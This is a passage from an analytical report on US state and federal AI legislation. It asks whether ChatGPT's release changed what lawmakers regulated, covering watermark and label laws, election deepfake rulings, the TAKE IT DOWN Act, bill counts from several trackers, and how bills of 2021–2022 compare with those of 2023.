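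SB 942 covers pictures and sound but not text, so it would not have applied to ChatGPT as first released. Paying users could generate images in ChatGPT from October 2023, and the act would apply to such images but not to the text that accompanied them. The act can still apply to tools with prompt boxes, because people also type descriptions into image generators.

| Measure | Main requirement | Text | Images and video | Audio |
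|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Disclosure Act, 2023 | A fixed disclaimer on any output | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI Labeling Act, 2023 | A clear label, plus metadata except on text | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| REAL Political Advertisements Act, 2023 | A statement in political advertisements | No | Yes | Not on its own |
| Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, 2023 | No deceptive media of federal candidates | No | Yes | Yes |
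| COPIED Act, 2024 | Labels showing origin; no removing them | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| California SB 942, 2024 | Hidden labels and a free detection tool | No | Yes | Yes |

Only SB 942 became law. It was due to become operative on 1 January 2026, but *California Assembly Bill 853* delayed it until 2 August 2026. AB 853 also added duties for large online platforms from 2027 and for makers of cameras and other recording devices from 2028. Both sets of duties concern records of where a file came from, which are better suited to photographs and recordings than to prose.

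When the act took effect, it applied to providers whose systems had more than a million monthly visitors or users. Each violation carried a $5,000 penalty, and each day counted separately. Less than two months later, California rewrote the act through SB 1000, which took effect immediately on 30 September 2026. SB 1000 removed the million-user threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). It also dropped the requirement to offer a visible label and replaced the detection tool with one that checks for labels, though the tool must still let people assess whether the provider's system made the item. The hidden labels are still compulsory where technically feasible, and still apply only to images, video and audio.

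One possible reason for leaving text out appears in the California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), an analysis of SB 1000. It begins with the observation that audio recordings, video recordings and still images "can be powerful evidence of the truth". The election bills reflect the same concern about fake evidence. But the analysis dates from April 2026, so it is only weak evidence of why legislators dropped text two years earlier.

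### Why text is hard to label

A drafter might also leave text out of a bill because labels on text work badly. A senator could start with ChatGPT in mind, learn that nobody knows how to watermark a short email reliably, and write a bill about images instead. If so, a bill's focus on images is weaker evidence that its drafter was not thinking about chatbots.

A hidden watermark in text works by steering the model's choice among words that would do about equally well, in a pattern that software can detect later. This can't be done when only one wording is correct, as when a user asks for the opening sentence of *Moby-Dick*, an example given by Fábrega and colleagues. A company could add a notice after the sentence, but anyone could delete it. The researchers found that every bill that put the labeling duty on providers required labels on outputs in terms so broad that providers couldn't comply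 if courts read them literally.

Text watermarks can also typically carry only a few bits, far too little for a company's name, a version number and a date. The researchers raise this as a difficulty for SB 942, which requires all of those details. But the act's labels do not apply to text, and a label can provide the details through a link to a permanent website, which makes the objection less serious. Images and audio generally have more room, and a file's metadata can hold much more than a watermark.

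Across the industry, companies also labelled images more often than other kinds of output. OpenAI developed a watermark for text but decided not to deploy it. Its stated concerns included false accusations, stigma for people writing in a second language, and the ease of removing the mark. It may also have had a commercial reason, since 30 per cent of users in a survey said they would stop using ChatGPT if it watermarked its output. Google, however, deployed watermarks for text as well as for images and audio.

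Technical difficulty probably doesn't explain most of the drafting, though. The bills show little sign that their drafters had studied the technology. Of the 14 that would require a hidden label, only SB 942 and another California bill, AB 3211, mention how anyone would detect it. Read literally, the others would let a company comply with a watermark that nobody can find. Ten documents refer to robustness, meaning how well a label survives editing, but none mentions any other technical property, such as how often a detector raises a false alarm or how easily someone could forge a label. Since the drafters overlooked so much, the limited capacity of watermarks was probably not their main reason for excluding text. SB 942 may be an exception, since it does address detection.

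Pennsylvania's H 2660 contains a watermark rule for pictures that fits text badly. The bill defines a watermark as a mark on an AI-generated "image, simulation or video" and would require it to cover 30 per cent of the content with at least 50 per cent opacity. Because the bill also covers AI-generated text, it seems to require a translucent mark over about a third of the words in an essay.

Seven of the bills would have prohibited people from removing labels. Such bans could cover ordinary actions that destroy a hidden mark, such as compressing an image or tidying the spaces in a document. They could also cover researchers who try to remove watermarks to test their reliability. Only Ohio's S 217 limited its ban to people who meant to hide that AI had made the content. According to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), California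 has since prohibited deleting a digital watermark, in a law that Governor Newsom signed on the same day as SB 1000.

Another law from that day makes clear that public comments at local government meetings must come from real people rather than AI bots. It could affect AI-written text without requiring a label.

### Election deepfakes in court

In September 2024 Newsom also signed three laws on deceptive AI content in elections. One of them, AB 2355, requires disclosure in political advertisements and is among the seven enacted documents in the collection. The other two went further, and John Mendez, a federal judge in Sacramento, ruled against both in August 2025.

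AB 2655 would have required large social media platforms to remove deepfakes of candidates that users reported close to an election, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). Elon Musk's X Corp. and the video site Rumble challenged the law. In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025), Judge Mendez held that the law conflicted with the immunity Section 230 gives online services, and did not decide the companies' free-speech claims. The injunction protects only X Corp. and Rumble, but the reasoning would apply to any similar platform.

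AB 2839 allowed anyone who received "materially deceptive" election content to sue the person who distributed it. The law defined such content as "audio or visual media" that someone had intentionally created or altered digitally and that a reasonable person would take for "an authentic record". This definition would exclude a made-up written news story, however convincing a chatbot made it. The law would apply to a fake video whether or not AI had produced it, since any digital alteration was enough.

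The challengers to AB 2839 included Christopher Kohls, who posts political parodies online as "Mr Reagan", and the satirical website The Babylon Bee. The law allowed satire only with a disclaimer in a prescribed format. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), Judge Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California found that the law treated speech differently according to its subject, viewpoint and speaker. For example, it punished deceptive content likely to harm a candidate but not deceptive content likely to help one. These distinctions triggered strict scrutiny, under which a state must show that its law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Mendez accepted that protecting elections from deepfakes was a compelling interest, but held that California had not used the least restrictive means and that the law was too vague.

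The ruling makes labels look less safe as an alternative to bans. Bloomberg Law's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’* (2025) reports that Mendez wrote that the law both censored speech and compelled it. The disclaimer was the compelled speech. Courts may uphold a short notice on a paid advertisement even if they reject one on a joke, and neither ruling concerned AB 2355. But a legislator who chose labels in 2023 because they seemed constitutionally secure was taking a bigger risk than it may have appeared.

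The rulings came too late to influence the bills of 2023 and 2024, but concern about free speech already existed, as the Louisiana governor's veto shows. Fábrega and colleagues also cite a 2024 document in which the Federal Communications Commission asked whether requiring AI disclosures in political advertisements would violate the First Amendment, and tentatively concluded that its proposal would serve the amendment's goals.

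Courts have continued to rule against such laws. Hansen reported in *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment* that in September 2026 Susan Watters, a federal judge in Montana, ruled for a political action committee accused of breaking a new state law on election deepfakes. Shapanka wrote in *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms* that there were still no federal rules on AI in elections and no consensus among the states.

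### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

Congress passed a law about sexual deepfakes, the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar introduced it in June 2024, and the Senate passed it that December, but the House did not vote on it before the 118th Congress ended. The senators reintroduced it in January 2025, and President Trump signed it on 19 May.

The act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, subject to certain conditions and exceptions. It covers real images and "digital forgeries", fakes that a reasonable person could not tell from an authentic image. Online platforms had a year to set up a way for people to report such images. They must now remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against those that do not.

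AI matters to this law because it makes convincing fakes easy to produce, but most of the act would work the same way if AI did not exist. A person who posts a real photograph of a former partner without consent can commit the crime, and the platform has the same 48 hours to take it down. The act covers only visual material, so it does not cover a sexual story that a chatbot writes about a real person.

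The duties also begin only when somebody publishes or threatens to publish an image. The act does not require image generator providers to prevent users from making such images or to label them. The removal duty falls mainly on services that host what their users post. A company that runs a chatbot and hosts no posts probably has no removal duty, even if its own system made the image.

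## How many bills were about generated content

Deepfakes were the most common subject of AI bills in state legislatures in 2024. By one count, they were the subject of about 43 per cent of the bills introduced and 63 per cent of those that became law. Generated content makes up a much smaller share of other lists for the same year, mostly because their compilers chose different bills. The compilers also sorted bills by subject, such as elections or health, rather than by what the bills regulated, so their figures are only a rough guide to how many bills attached duties to generated content.

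### State bills in 2024

The two percentages follow from totals that BSA, a trade association for business software companies, published in October 2024. Its members include Microsoft, OpenAI and Workday, according to Pluribus News.

Axios' *States are introducing 50 AI-related bills per week* reports that BSA had found 407 state AI bills by 7 February 2024, up from 67 a year earlier, and that nearly half concerned deepfakes. BSA's *2024 State Summary on AI* (2024) counts 693 bills for the whole year, up from 191 in 2023, even though four state legislatures did not meet in 2024. Of the 693, 113 became law. Lawmakers introduced more than 300 bills on deepfakes, and 71 became law.

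The other subjects in BSA's summary had far fewer bills. More than 40 bills dealt with state governments' own use of AI. Twelve states, including Colorado, considered broad bills on high-risk decisions. Nearly 20 bills covered digital replicas, which imitate a real person's voice or appearance. Digital replicas are also generated content, so adding these bills would raise the content share to about 46 per cent, unless BSA had already counted them as deepfake bills.

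BSA lobbies on AI policy, and its *2025 State AI Wave Building After 700 Bills in 2024* (2024) argues that national laws would work better than state ones. A large total helps that argument, so BSA had a reason to count generously. It had no obvious reason to exaggerate the share about deepfakes, because it wanted rules on impact assessments for AI that helps make important decisions about people.

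### Why other counts differ

The best check on BSA's breakdown comes from Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation. Rubenstein (2024), in *CR AI Policy Tracker*, sorted the state bills of 2024 by subject as they stood on 5 September. He found 111 bills on deepfakes, 35 that would set up task forces or studies, 20 on bias in automated decisions, and 10 on watermarks or other records of where content came from. Governors had signed 34 of the deepfake bills but only two of the bills on automated decisions. (The 34 is a little low, because several California bills were still waiting for a signature.)

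Both counts put deepfakes far ahead of every other subject, but Rubenstein counted only about a third as many deepfake bills as BSA. One reason is that many states let legislators introduce the same bill in both chambers, and Rubenstein listed such pairs once. This can't explain the whole gap, because even if all of BSA's roughly 300 deepfake bills came in pairs, merging them would still leave about 150. Rubenstein also left out bills that mentioned AI without focusing on it, and a bill against fake intimate images may barely mention AI.

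Ugwuoke and Sanfilippo (2025), in *The Current Landscape of Deepfake Legislation in the United States*, analysed 319 state deepfake bills from 2019 to 2024. BSA's figure for 2024 alone is nearly as large, which is another sign that BSA counted broadly. Ugwuoke and Sanfilippo did find a surge in 2024, but it would explain the similar totals only if there had been almost no deepfake bills in earlier years.

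Lists from the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) give a very different impression. For 2023, NCSL's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) counts 50 bills on government use of AI, 38 on private-sector use, 28 on "responsible use" (mostly rules against discrimination), 24 on studies and 9 on elections. It has no category for generated content. *Six Years of Proposed AI Legislation Across the US States* (Nazareno and Douglas-Glenn) combines NCSL's annual lists and counts 132 bills in 2023 and 470 in 2024. Over the six years from 2019, the most common topics were again government use, private-sector use and studies.

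These figures probably understate legislators' interest in deepfakes, because NCSL keeps a separate list of deepfake bills. The general list includes some deepfake laws but probably far from all of them, which may also explain part of the gap between NCSL's 470 bills and BSA's 693.

Other totals for 2024 fall in between. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* gives 635 bills, of which 99 became law. The Kentucky Legislative Oversight and Investigations Committee's *Legislative Oversight And Investigations Committee Meeting Request* (2024) gives 479 bills and 68 laws. The committee's staff named a subject for only 31 of the 68 laws. Eight were about elections, including deepfakes, and four were about criminal uses such as AI-made child sexual abuse images. If only those twelve are counted, 18 per cent of the enacted laws were about content, but the staff's answer doesn't show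 how many of the 37 laws without a named subject were too.

The trackers' totals differ by more than 200 bills, but in each, between 14 and 16 per cent of bills succeeded.

The record is weakest for 2023, the year that matters most for judging ChatGPT's influence. BSA's summary gives no deepfake share for that year, so its figures cannot show whether the share rose after ChatGPT's release. MultiState's *State AI Legislation* counted over 160 state bills during 2023 and found that only "a few" focused on generative models. Most fell under facial recognition, bias, deepfakes, social media, government use or studies. If typing prompts turned legislators towards generated content, the effect was modest in the first sessions after the release, and the surge in deepfake bills came a year later.

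### Deepfake bills and bills about all AI output

Most of the deepfake bills Rubenstein counted dealt with intimate images or election campaigns. They covered generated content, but in the form of pictures, video and voices, which ChatGPT could not make when it launched.

Bills to label all AI output fit the hypothesis better, but they were much rarer. Rubenstein's category for watermarks and records of origin contains ten bills, or one for every eleven on deepfakes. Even ten is an overcount, because the one law he names from the category, Utah's SB 131, covers only audio and visual material meant to influence voting. A high share of bills about generated content in 2024 is therefore much better evidence of worry about deepfakes than of the chatbot interface's influence.

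Copying inflates the numbers further. Matt Lenz of BSA told Axios that "a lot of the deepfake language is similar across states" and that BSA was seeing a lot of coordination. If twenty legislators introduce the same model bill, a tracker records twenty bills, though perhaps only one person decided what the bill should regulate. Each sponsor chose to introduce that text, so the copies are still some evidence of what legislators thought worth doing.

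### What Congress enacted

Hatz and colleagues note that AI bills in Congress rose from 88 in 2022 to 181 in 2023. A search of official records described in *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) found 558 bills with titles about AI in the six Congresses since 2015, only 14 of which became law.

AGORA nevertheless holds 147 AI-related documents that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025. The two figures cover different years, but the main difference is what they count. AGORA's compilers split large laws into parts, so a single section about AI in a defence act counts as one document.

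In *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA*, Narayanan and Subbu Rathinam (2025) analysed the 147 documents for the Emerging Technology Observatory, which runs the archive. They traced 111 to the annual defence authorisation acts, which set policy for the armed forces and authorise their spending. The other 36 came from 19 laws. A typical section, from the defence act for fiscal year 2024, orders a pilot programme on using AI to plan in-flight refuelling.

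Most of the 147 bills order a study or an evaluation, support research and training, bring interested groups together, or tell an agency to write further guidance. Narayanan and Subbu Rathinam found that very few place concrete requirements on AI systems. Some concern generated content, but these are similarly mild. For example, the IOGAN Act of 2020 directs the National Science Foundation to support research on detecting synthetic material but places no requirements on the people who make it.

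The timing also weakens any link to ChatGPT. More of the documents came from the defence act for fiscal year 2023 than from any other year's act. President Biden signed it on 23 December 2022, about three weeks after ChatGPT's release, but Congress had settled nearly all of its text by the time the chatbot came out.

The 147 documents are good evidence of what Congress could agree on, mostly in a defence bill it passes every year, but not of what members wanted to regulate. For example, they include the refuelling programme but omit a senator's failed bill on chatbot labels.

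### Laws that affect AI companies

The Future of Privacy Forum, a data privacy think tank, keeps a shorter list. Its *From Proposal to Passage* (2026) counts 27 state laws enacted from 2023 to 2025, plus the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act, that directly or indirectly affect private companies developing or deploying AI. (One of the 27 is actually a New York City law.) The accompanying chart, *Enacted AI Legislation* (2026), sorts the laws by type.

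| Type of law | 2023–2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI transparency | 4 | 1 |
| Data privacy | 2 | 1 |
| Employment | 2 | 0 |
| High-risk AI | 1 | 0 |
| Intellectual property | 1 | 0 |
| Chatbots | 0 | 5 |
| Health | 0 | 4 |
| Government use and liability | 0 | 3 |
| Frontier models (the most capable ones) | 0 | 2 |
| Innovation | 0 | 1 |

Generative AI transparency is the largest type in 2023–2024, but the four laws under that heading regulate different things, so its size may support the hypothesis less than it seems to. Two California laws regulate the output. SB 942 requires hidden labels on generated media, and AB 3030 requires a notice on patient messages that generative AI wrote and no licensed professional reviewed. Utah's SB 149 mainly concerns the conversation. California's AB 2013 concerns training, since it makes developers publish information about their training data.

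Three of the ten laws regulate generated content: SB 942, AB 3030 and Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects musicians' voices from AI imitation. Four regulate decisions about people: the Colorado AI Act, an Illinois law on employment, New York City's rule on hiring software, and the right in Minnesota's privacy law to question the result of automated profiling. One regulates conversation, and two regulate training or the data inside a model. With so few laws, moving one to another group would change the balance, and New York's city council passed its rule in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Still, decision laws slightly outnumber content laws, and the Future of Privacy Forum describes 2024 as a year that emphasised high-risk decisions.

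BSA counted 71 deepfake laws for 2024, and nearly all are missing from this list, probably because most deepfake laws apply to whoever makes or posts the fake, such as a campaign or a former partner. They place few requirements on the company that built the software.

### How the denominator changes the answer

Suppose a journalist asks what share of the new AI legislation was about generated content. Each of the following answers uses real figures.

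| What the journalist counts | Total | Generated content | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| State bills introduced in 2024 (BSA) | 693 | More than 300 | About 43% |
| State bills enacted in 2024 (BSA) | 113 | 71 | 63% |
| State and city laws affecting AI companies, 2023–2024 (Future of Privacy Forum) | 10 | 3 | 30% |
| BSA's 113 state laws plus the 147 federal documents in AGORA | 260 | At least 71 | At least 27% |

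Deepfake bills made up 43 per cent of the AI bills introduced but 63 per cent of those enacted, because they passed more often. About 24 per cent of them became law, compared with about 11 per cent of all other AI bills, assuming that BSA's total includes all of its deepfake bills. The pattern is similar in Rubenstein's narrower count, where 31 per cent of deepfake bills were signed, compared with 10 per cent of bills on automated decisions. Counting only enacted laws would therefore overstate how much of legislators' effort went into deepfakes.

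The last row is a bad count, though easy to make by accident. It adds five years of federal provisions to one year of state laws, and counts a section on refuelling aircraft the same as the whole Colorado AI Act. It also counts none of the federal documents as concerning deepfakes, so the share is a minimum.

Bills introduced are the best of these denominators for measuring what lawmakers tried to regulate. By that count, generated content was the largest subject of state AI bills in 2024, but it made up less than half of the total. The Future of Privacy Forum's list is more useful for studying what the new laws required of AI companies.

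No comparable share exists for bills introduced in Congress. The collection by Fábrega and colleagues cannot be used to calculate one because it includes only content bills.

### What a language model found in the archive

The largest attempt to describe AGORA's contents is the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map*. Its researchers used a language model to read more than 1,000 documents from the archive as of 23 March 2026. They chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 after comparing five models with six human reviewers on six documents, according to CSET, the Georgetown centre behind AGORA. The model scored each document on 24 risks, giving one point if the document did not mention the risk, two if it mentioned the risk briefly, and three if it described measures against the risk in some detail.

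The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI System Technical Scope*, an earlier edition of these results, reports that the documents gave broader coverage to "AI systems" and "AI models" than to "generative AI". This is weak evidence against the idea that lawmakers thought mainly about chatbots and image generators, because a tally of terms doesn't show what a bill would require. A bill to label deepfakes, for example, will often use the phrase "AI system".

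The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that the documents mention risks most often in connection with deployment and with operation and monitoring. This pattern fits the hypothesis and the alternatives equally well. Chatbot users see the finished product, not its training, so bills inspired by chatbots would focus on these stages. But software that screens job applicants also does its harm after deployment, so many bills about automated decisions would produce the same result.

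*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* gives figures for 684 federal documents from January 2020 to January 2026. Multi-agent risks, which arise when several AI systems interact, were among the least covered. Nine documents mention them, only one in any detail. The security of AI systems appears in 332 documents and dangerous capabilities in 123. False or misleading information, the category closest to a chatbot's wrong answers, appears in 91. Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale appear in 130, and fraud, scams and manipulation in 160. As a group, the documents thus covered security at least as much as what AI says or depicts, which is unsurprising given how many of them come from defence acts.

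The figure for multi-agent risks does not count documents about agents in general, because a single agent can cause harm without a second AI system.

The map has other limits. Most of the documents are American, federal and only proposed, and they are not confined to 2023 and 2024. The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that the model tends to classify a document as covering a risk when the document only contains governance language. A systematic check of the classifications is still under way. This error would inflate the counts, so the finding that few documents cover multi-agent risks is probably more reliable than the finding that many cover security.

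A reliable count of AI bills by subject for 2023 and 2024 is possible, at least for Congress, but nobody appears to have published one. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AGORA Dataset* (2026) is free to download, and its *Documentation* explains that the data include the date each bill was proposed and any of 77 tags for harms, strategies and other themes. No tag corresponds to the regulated object, so someone would still have to read the bills and decide what each one's main duty was. State bills are harder to count because AGORA's staff have collected state documents as they came across them, so the collection may not be representative.

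## Bills written before ChatGPT compared with bills written after

If ChatGPT changed what legislators wanted to regulate, the bills of 2023 should be different in content from those of 2021 and 2022, as well as more numerous. Comparing the two periods is the closest thing to a test of cause, because many of the same people served in Congress before and after the chatbot's release, and some of them introduced the same bill both times.

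### Two lists of federal bills

In *Federal AI Legislation* (Lenhart, 2023), Anna Lenhart examined whether the definitions in each of 32 bills from the 117th Congress (January 2021 to January 2023) would cover a tool such as ChatGPT or DALL·E. The review is a companion to Lenhart's later list of bills from the 118th Congress.

Lenhart began that review in April 2023, in response to press reports that Congress had proposed nothing to deal with AI's dangers. She chose bills that were relevant to generative AI, though most of the bills' sponsors had been thinking about social media or privacy. The review is good evidence that certain ideas existed before ChatGPT, but it can't show how common they were.

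Both reviews omit intellectual property and the workforce, among other subjects, and the earlier one also omits national security. The workforce exclusion matters most here because it removes many decision bills, including the No Robot Bosses Act of 2023. That bill would have restricted AI decision tools at work, according to Rogers's (2023) review of that year's bills for the tracking company BillTrack50. Lenhart's second list also stops in October 2023, less than halfway through the 118th Congress.

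### Bots, deepfakes and automated decisions

California's SB 1001, passed in 2018, prohibits using an automated online account to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. A clear disclosure is enough to comply. The law was mainly a response to fake accounts on social media. Because California legislators addressed bot disclosure before ChatGPT existed, Utah's similar 2024 rule is weaker evidence of the chatbot's influence.

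Virginia passed the first state law on deepfakes in 2019, according to Rogers. The same year, California and Texas banned deepfakes meant to influence elections, and California passed a separate law against pornographic deepfakes made without the subject's consent.

Congress took up deepfakes in June 2019, when the House Intelligence Committee held a hearing for which the law professor Danielle Citron submitted written testimony (Citron, 2019). In the same week, Representative Yvette Clarke of New York introduced the DEEP FAKES Accountability Act. Legislators feared that faked videos would spread disinformation before the 2020 election (Frost, 2019). Two weeks later, members of both parties introduced the *Deepfakes Report Act of 2019* (U.S. Congress, 2019), which would have required an annual government report on the technology. The *Deepfakes in Federal Elections Prohibition Act* followed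 in March 2020 (LegiScan, 2020).

In 2020, almost two years before ChatGPT was released, Congress passed a research law about the outputs of generative AI, the Identifying Outputs of Generative Adversarial Networks (IOGAN) Act. A generative adversarial network is an older kind of image generator, in which one program makes fakes and another learns to spot them.

Decision bills were also well established. Clarke sponsored the Algorithmic Accountability Act in the House, and Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker sponsored it in the Senate. It would have made companies assess, before and after putting them to use, the effects of automated systems that make "critical decisions" about matters such as jobs, housing and healthcare. A bill from Senator Rob Portman would have made companies liable for discriminatory decisions made with AI, just as they would be for decisions made without it.

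State legislators were working on similar subjects. *Assessing the State of AI Policy* (DeFranco and Biersmith, 2024) reports AI bills or resolutions in seventeen states in 2022. Its examples include a Massachusetts bill on automated decision systems, a Michigan bill to review the algorithms of the state's unemployment agency, and a Colorado task force on facial recognition. These examples come from the general list kept by the National Conference of State Legislatures, which tracks deepfake bills separately, so they probably make bills on automated decisions look more dominant than they were.

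Very few of the earlier federal bills dealt with training. Lenhart found that none of the risk and transparency proposals in the 117th Congress had specific rules on disclosing training data or on red teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave to find its faults) for general-purpose AI. The Algorithmic Accountability Act came fairly close, since it would have required companies to keep records of the data they used to develop a decision system. Legislators had not been paying attention to the training of large models before ChatGPT, so if the 2023 bills neglected it, that was not because a chatbot had drawn attention away.

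### What sponsors left unchanged

Lenhart's second list includes fifteen bills that members brought back from an earlier Congress. Ten of them carry the note "no major changes related to generative AI", and an eleventh, on children's privacy, has a nearly identical note. The ten include the Algorithmic Accountability Act and bills on privacy, targeted advertising, competition and researchers' access to data from online platforms. (One of the other bills did gain a reference to AI, as a possible substitute for testing on animals.)

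A sponsor might leave a bill unchanged because it already covered chatbots. The Data Care Act would have barred online services from using identifying data in ways that caused users foreseeable physical or financial harm. Lenhart thought a prompt would probably count as identifying data. If so, the bill would already have prohibited some harmful chatbot answers.

But this can't explain all ten. The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act applied to services where people share content with other users, so Lenhart judged that it would probably miss a standalone generative tool. Its sponsors also reintroduced it without major changes. Since sponsors left the wording largely alone whether or not it covered chatbots, habit and lack of time seem more likely explanations than a considered view about ChatGPT.

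The Kids Online Safety Act changed in the opposite direction from what the hypothesis predicts. The 2022 version applied to any "online platform that connects to the internet" that minors were likely to use, which would probably have included most generative AI tools. It would have required companies to take reasonable measures to prevent harms such as self-harm, eating disorders and addiction-like behaviour among minors. Senators introduced a similar version in May 2023, but that July they changed the definition of an online platform to one that mainly provides "a community forum for user generated content". Lenhart concluded that the bill probably no longer covered generative AI tools.

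Eight months after ChatGPT's release, senators seem to have removed chatbots from one of the few bills that would have dealt with what a long conversation might do to a child. Richard Blumenthal, one of the bill's two lead sponsors, clearly knew about chatbots, since he had introduced S.1993, the bill on immunity for generative AI, only the month before. The narrowing may have had nothing to do with AI, because a bill that covers every online platform attracts many opponents.

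Senator Michael Bennet revised his Digital Platform Commission Act, which would have created a new federal regulator, to make its coverage of AI more explicit, according to The Hill's *Colorado senator proposes special regulator for Big Tech and AI*. Akin Gump's *Reintroduction of the Digital Platform Commission Act* (2023) reports that the revised definition of an "algorithmic process" included one that generates content. The *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023 Section-by-Section Summary* (2024), from Bennet's office, lists generating content alongside making decisions and determining how information is presented.

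But the commission would have had power over "digital platforms", which the bill defined as intermediaries for interactions between users "and" between users and sellers or the service itself. A chatbot that talks to one person at a time does not connect users with each other, so ChatGPT would fall outside the bill if a court read "and" as requiring both. Lenhart thought such a service might fall outside the bill for this reason. A court might instead give more weight to a phrase Bennet had added at the end, "including content primarily generated by algorithmic processes", which would have little purpose if the bill excluded chatbots.

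Bennet's revision is evidence that generative AI influenced a bill. It also shows how an older regulatory model can limit that influence, because he added generative AI to a definition written for social networks and online shops.

### What was new in 2023

Lenhart's second list has 27 bills introduced for the first time, counting House and Senate versions of the same bill once. Six are mainly about generated content. Four of those would have required labels or watermarks, and two would have banned certain deceptive material in elections. Among the 32 bills from the previous Congress, only the DEEP FAKES Accountability Act was mainly about generated content. The increase fits the hypothesis, though the six bills are less than a quarter of the new ones.

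The bills and proposals of 2023 also contained several kinds of duty that were new or nearly new. Most had a recognisable predecessor.

| New in 2023 | Nearest earlier proposal |
|---|---|
| Developers must label all output and act against users who remove the labels (AI Labeling Act) | Makers of deepfake software must build in the ability to add watermarks (DEEP FAKES Accountability Act, 2021) |
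| No immunity for claims involving generative AI (S.1993) | No immunity for content that a platform's algorithms promote |
| Licences for general-purpose models (a framework by Senators Blumenthal and Hawley) | New agencies to oversee digital platforms or personal data |
| Parental consent before minors use AI features, including chat (AI Shield for Kids Act) | A general duty to protect minors online (Kids Online Safety Act, 2022) |

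Duties on the makers of generators became broader and more central in 2023, but they had appeared in an earlier bill. Lenhart describes the AI Labeling Act as the first bipartisan bill aimed at labelling the output of generative tools, and says it differs from Clarke's earlier bill mainly in making developers responsible for keeping the labels in place. Clarke's bill had instead threatened individuals who removed labels with prison in some circumstances. But section 3 of her 2021 bill also placed duties on companies. If a software maker reasonably believed that people would use its product to create deepfakes, it had to make sure the product could insert watermarks and make users acknowledge their legal obligations.

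Lenhart knew of no proposal before the immunity bill that sought to limit Section 230 and focused on the use or provision of AI. The licensing framework gave GPT-4 as its example of a general-purpose model, so a product people knew as a chatbot seems to have influenced a proposal about models too.

Lenhart thought the main shift in 2023 was that lawmakers had begun to separate "near-term" risks, such as discrimination and harmful content, from "existential" ones, such as losing control of AI. Earlier bills had mostly concerned near-term risks. Some of the new bills addressed whether AI could help someone design a biological weapon, or sought to keep autonomous systems from launching nuclear weapons. The chatbot interface seems unlikely to have prompted the concern about nuclear launches.

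### From the DEEP FAKES Accountability Act to the REAL Act

Readers can follow one idea through the whole period in Clarke's work on deepfakes. Her 2019 bill had 29 sponsors, all Democrats, and died in committee, according to LegiScan's *DEEP FAKES Accountability Act* (2019). Its central rule, according to a law journal's assessment, *Manipulated Reality, Menaced Democracy*, required anyone who altered video or audio to make a deepfake to add a watermark and a written or spoken notice, and made failing to do so a crime.

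The U.S. Congress' *DEEP FAKES Accountability Act* (2021), reintroduced in April 2021, defines a deepfake as a recording, film, image or photograph, or something substantially derived from one, that seems to show a person saying or doing something they never said or did. A fake audio recording needs a spoken notice at the start and, if it runs longer than two minutes, another during each two-minute period after that. The bill has no equivalent rule for text.

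In May 2023 Clarke introduced a much smaller bill, the *REAL Political Advertisements Act* (2023). Lenhart calls it a narrowly tailored version of her earlier bill, and a comparison of the two texts supports this, with one exception.

| | DEEP FAKES Accountability Act, 2021 | REAL Political Advertisements Act, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Anything meant for distribution online | Political advertisements |
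| Material | Video, images and sound | Images and video |
| Must it falsely show a person? | Yes | No |
| Who has duties | The person who makes the fake, and makers of the software | The advertiser |
| Penalties in the bill | Fines, and up to five years in prison in some cases | None of its own |
| House committees | Three | One |

The exception is in the third row. The 2021 bill, which was about deception, would not have applied to a campaign advertisement with an AI-generated picture of an empty wheat field, because the picture misrepresents nobody. The REAL Act would have required a notice on the same advertisement, because it was about the use of AI, even where nobody was likely to be fooled. This difference is a small sign of the change in atmosphere after 2022, as is the REAL Act's opening statement, which refers to "revolutionary innovations in generative artificial intelligence".

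Much of the rest of the REAL Act came from a second predecessor, the *Honest Ads Act* (2019), which would have extended the rules for broadcast political advertising to the internet. That bill was a response to Russian interference in the 2016 election, including some 3,000 advertisements that Russian entities had bought on a social network. The REAL Act repeats the earlier bill's definition of an online platform almost word for word, including the threshold of 50 million monthly American visitors. It also repeats the format of the notice, which must last at least three seconds if spoken and four if written on a video. Both bills set a starting date of 1 January, in 2020 for the Honest Ads Act and in 2024 for the REAL Act.

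Clarke seems to have narrowed her bill for practical reasons. Lenhart explains that the change let Clarke draw attention to an approaching problem and place the bill within the jurisdiction of the House Administration Committee, which handles federal elections. The 2021 bill had gone to Judiciary, Energy and Commerce, and Homeland Security, any of which could have held it up. In the Senate, the REAL Act's lead sponsor, Amy Klobuchar, chaired the committee that oversees elections, and Michael Bennet sat on it (Office of Senator Michael Bennet, *Bennet, Klobuchar, Booker Push to Regulate AI-Generated Content in Political Ads*, 2023).

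Clarke said she was responding to an AI-generated video advertisement attacking President Biden that the Republican National Committee had released the week before (International Business Times, *House Democrat Warns About AI-Generated Political Ads After 'Beat Biden' Video*).

In September 2023 she took the broader approach again, introducing the *DEEPFAKES Accountability Act* (U.S. Congress, 2023), which Lenhart's list does not include. Notices could now state that generative AI had made or altered the material. Online platforms would have needed a system to detect deepfakes, and the Federal Trade Commission would have enforced the duties on platforms and on companies that make deepfake tools. But the definition of a deepfake was the same as in 2021, apart from the spelling of the word, so written text still fit it only on a strained reading, almost ten months after ChatGPT's release.

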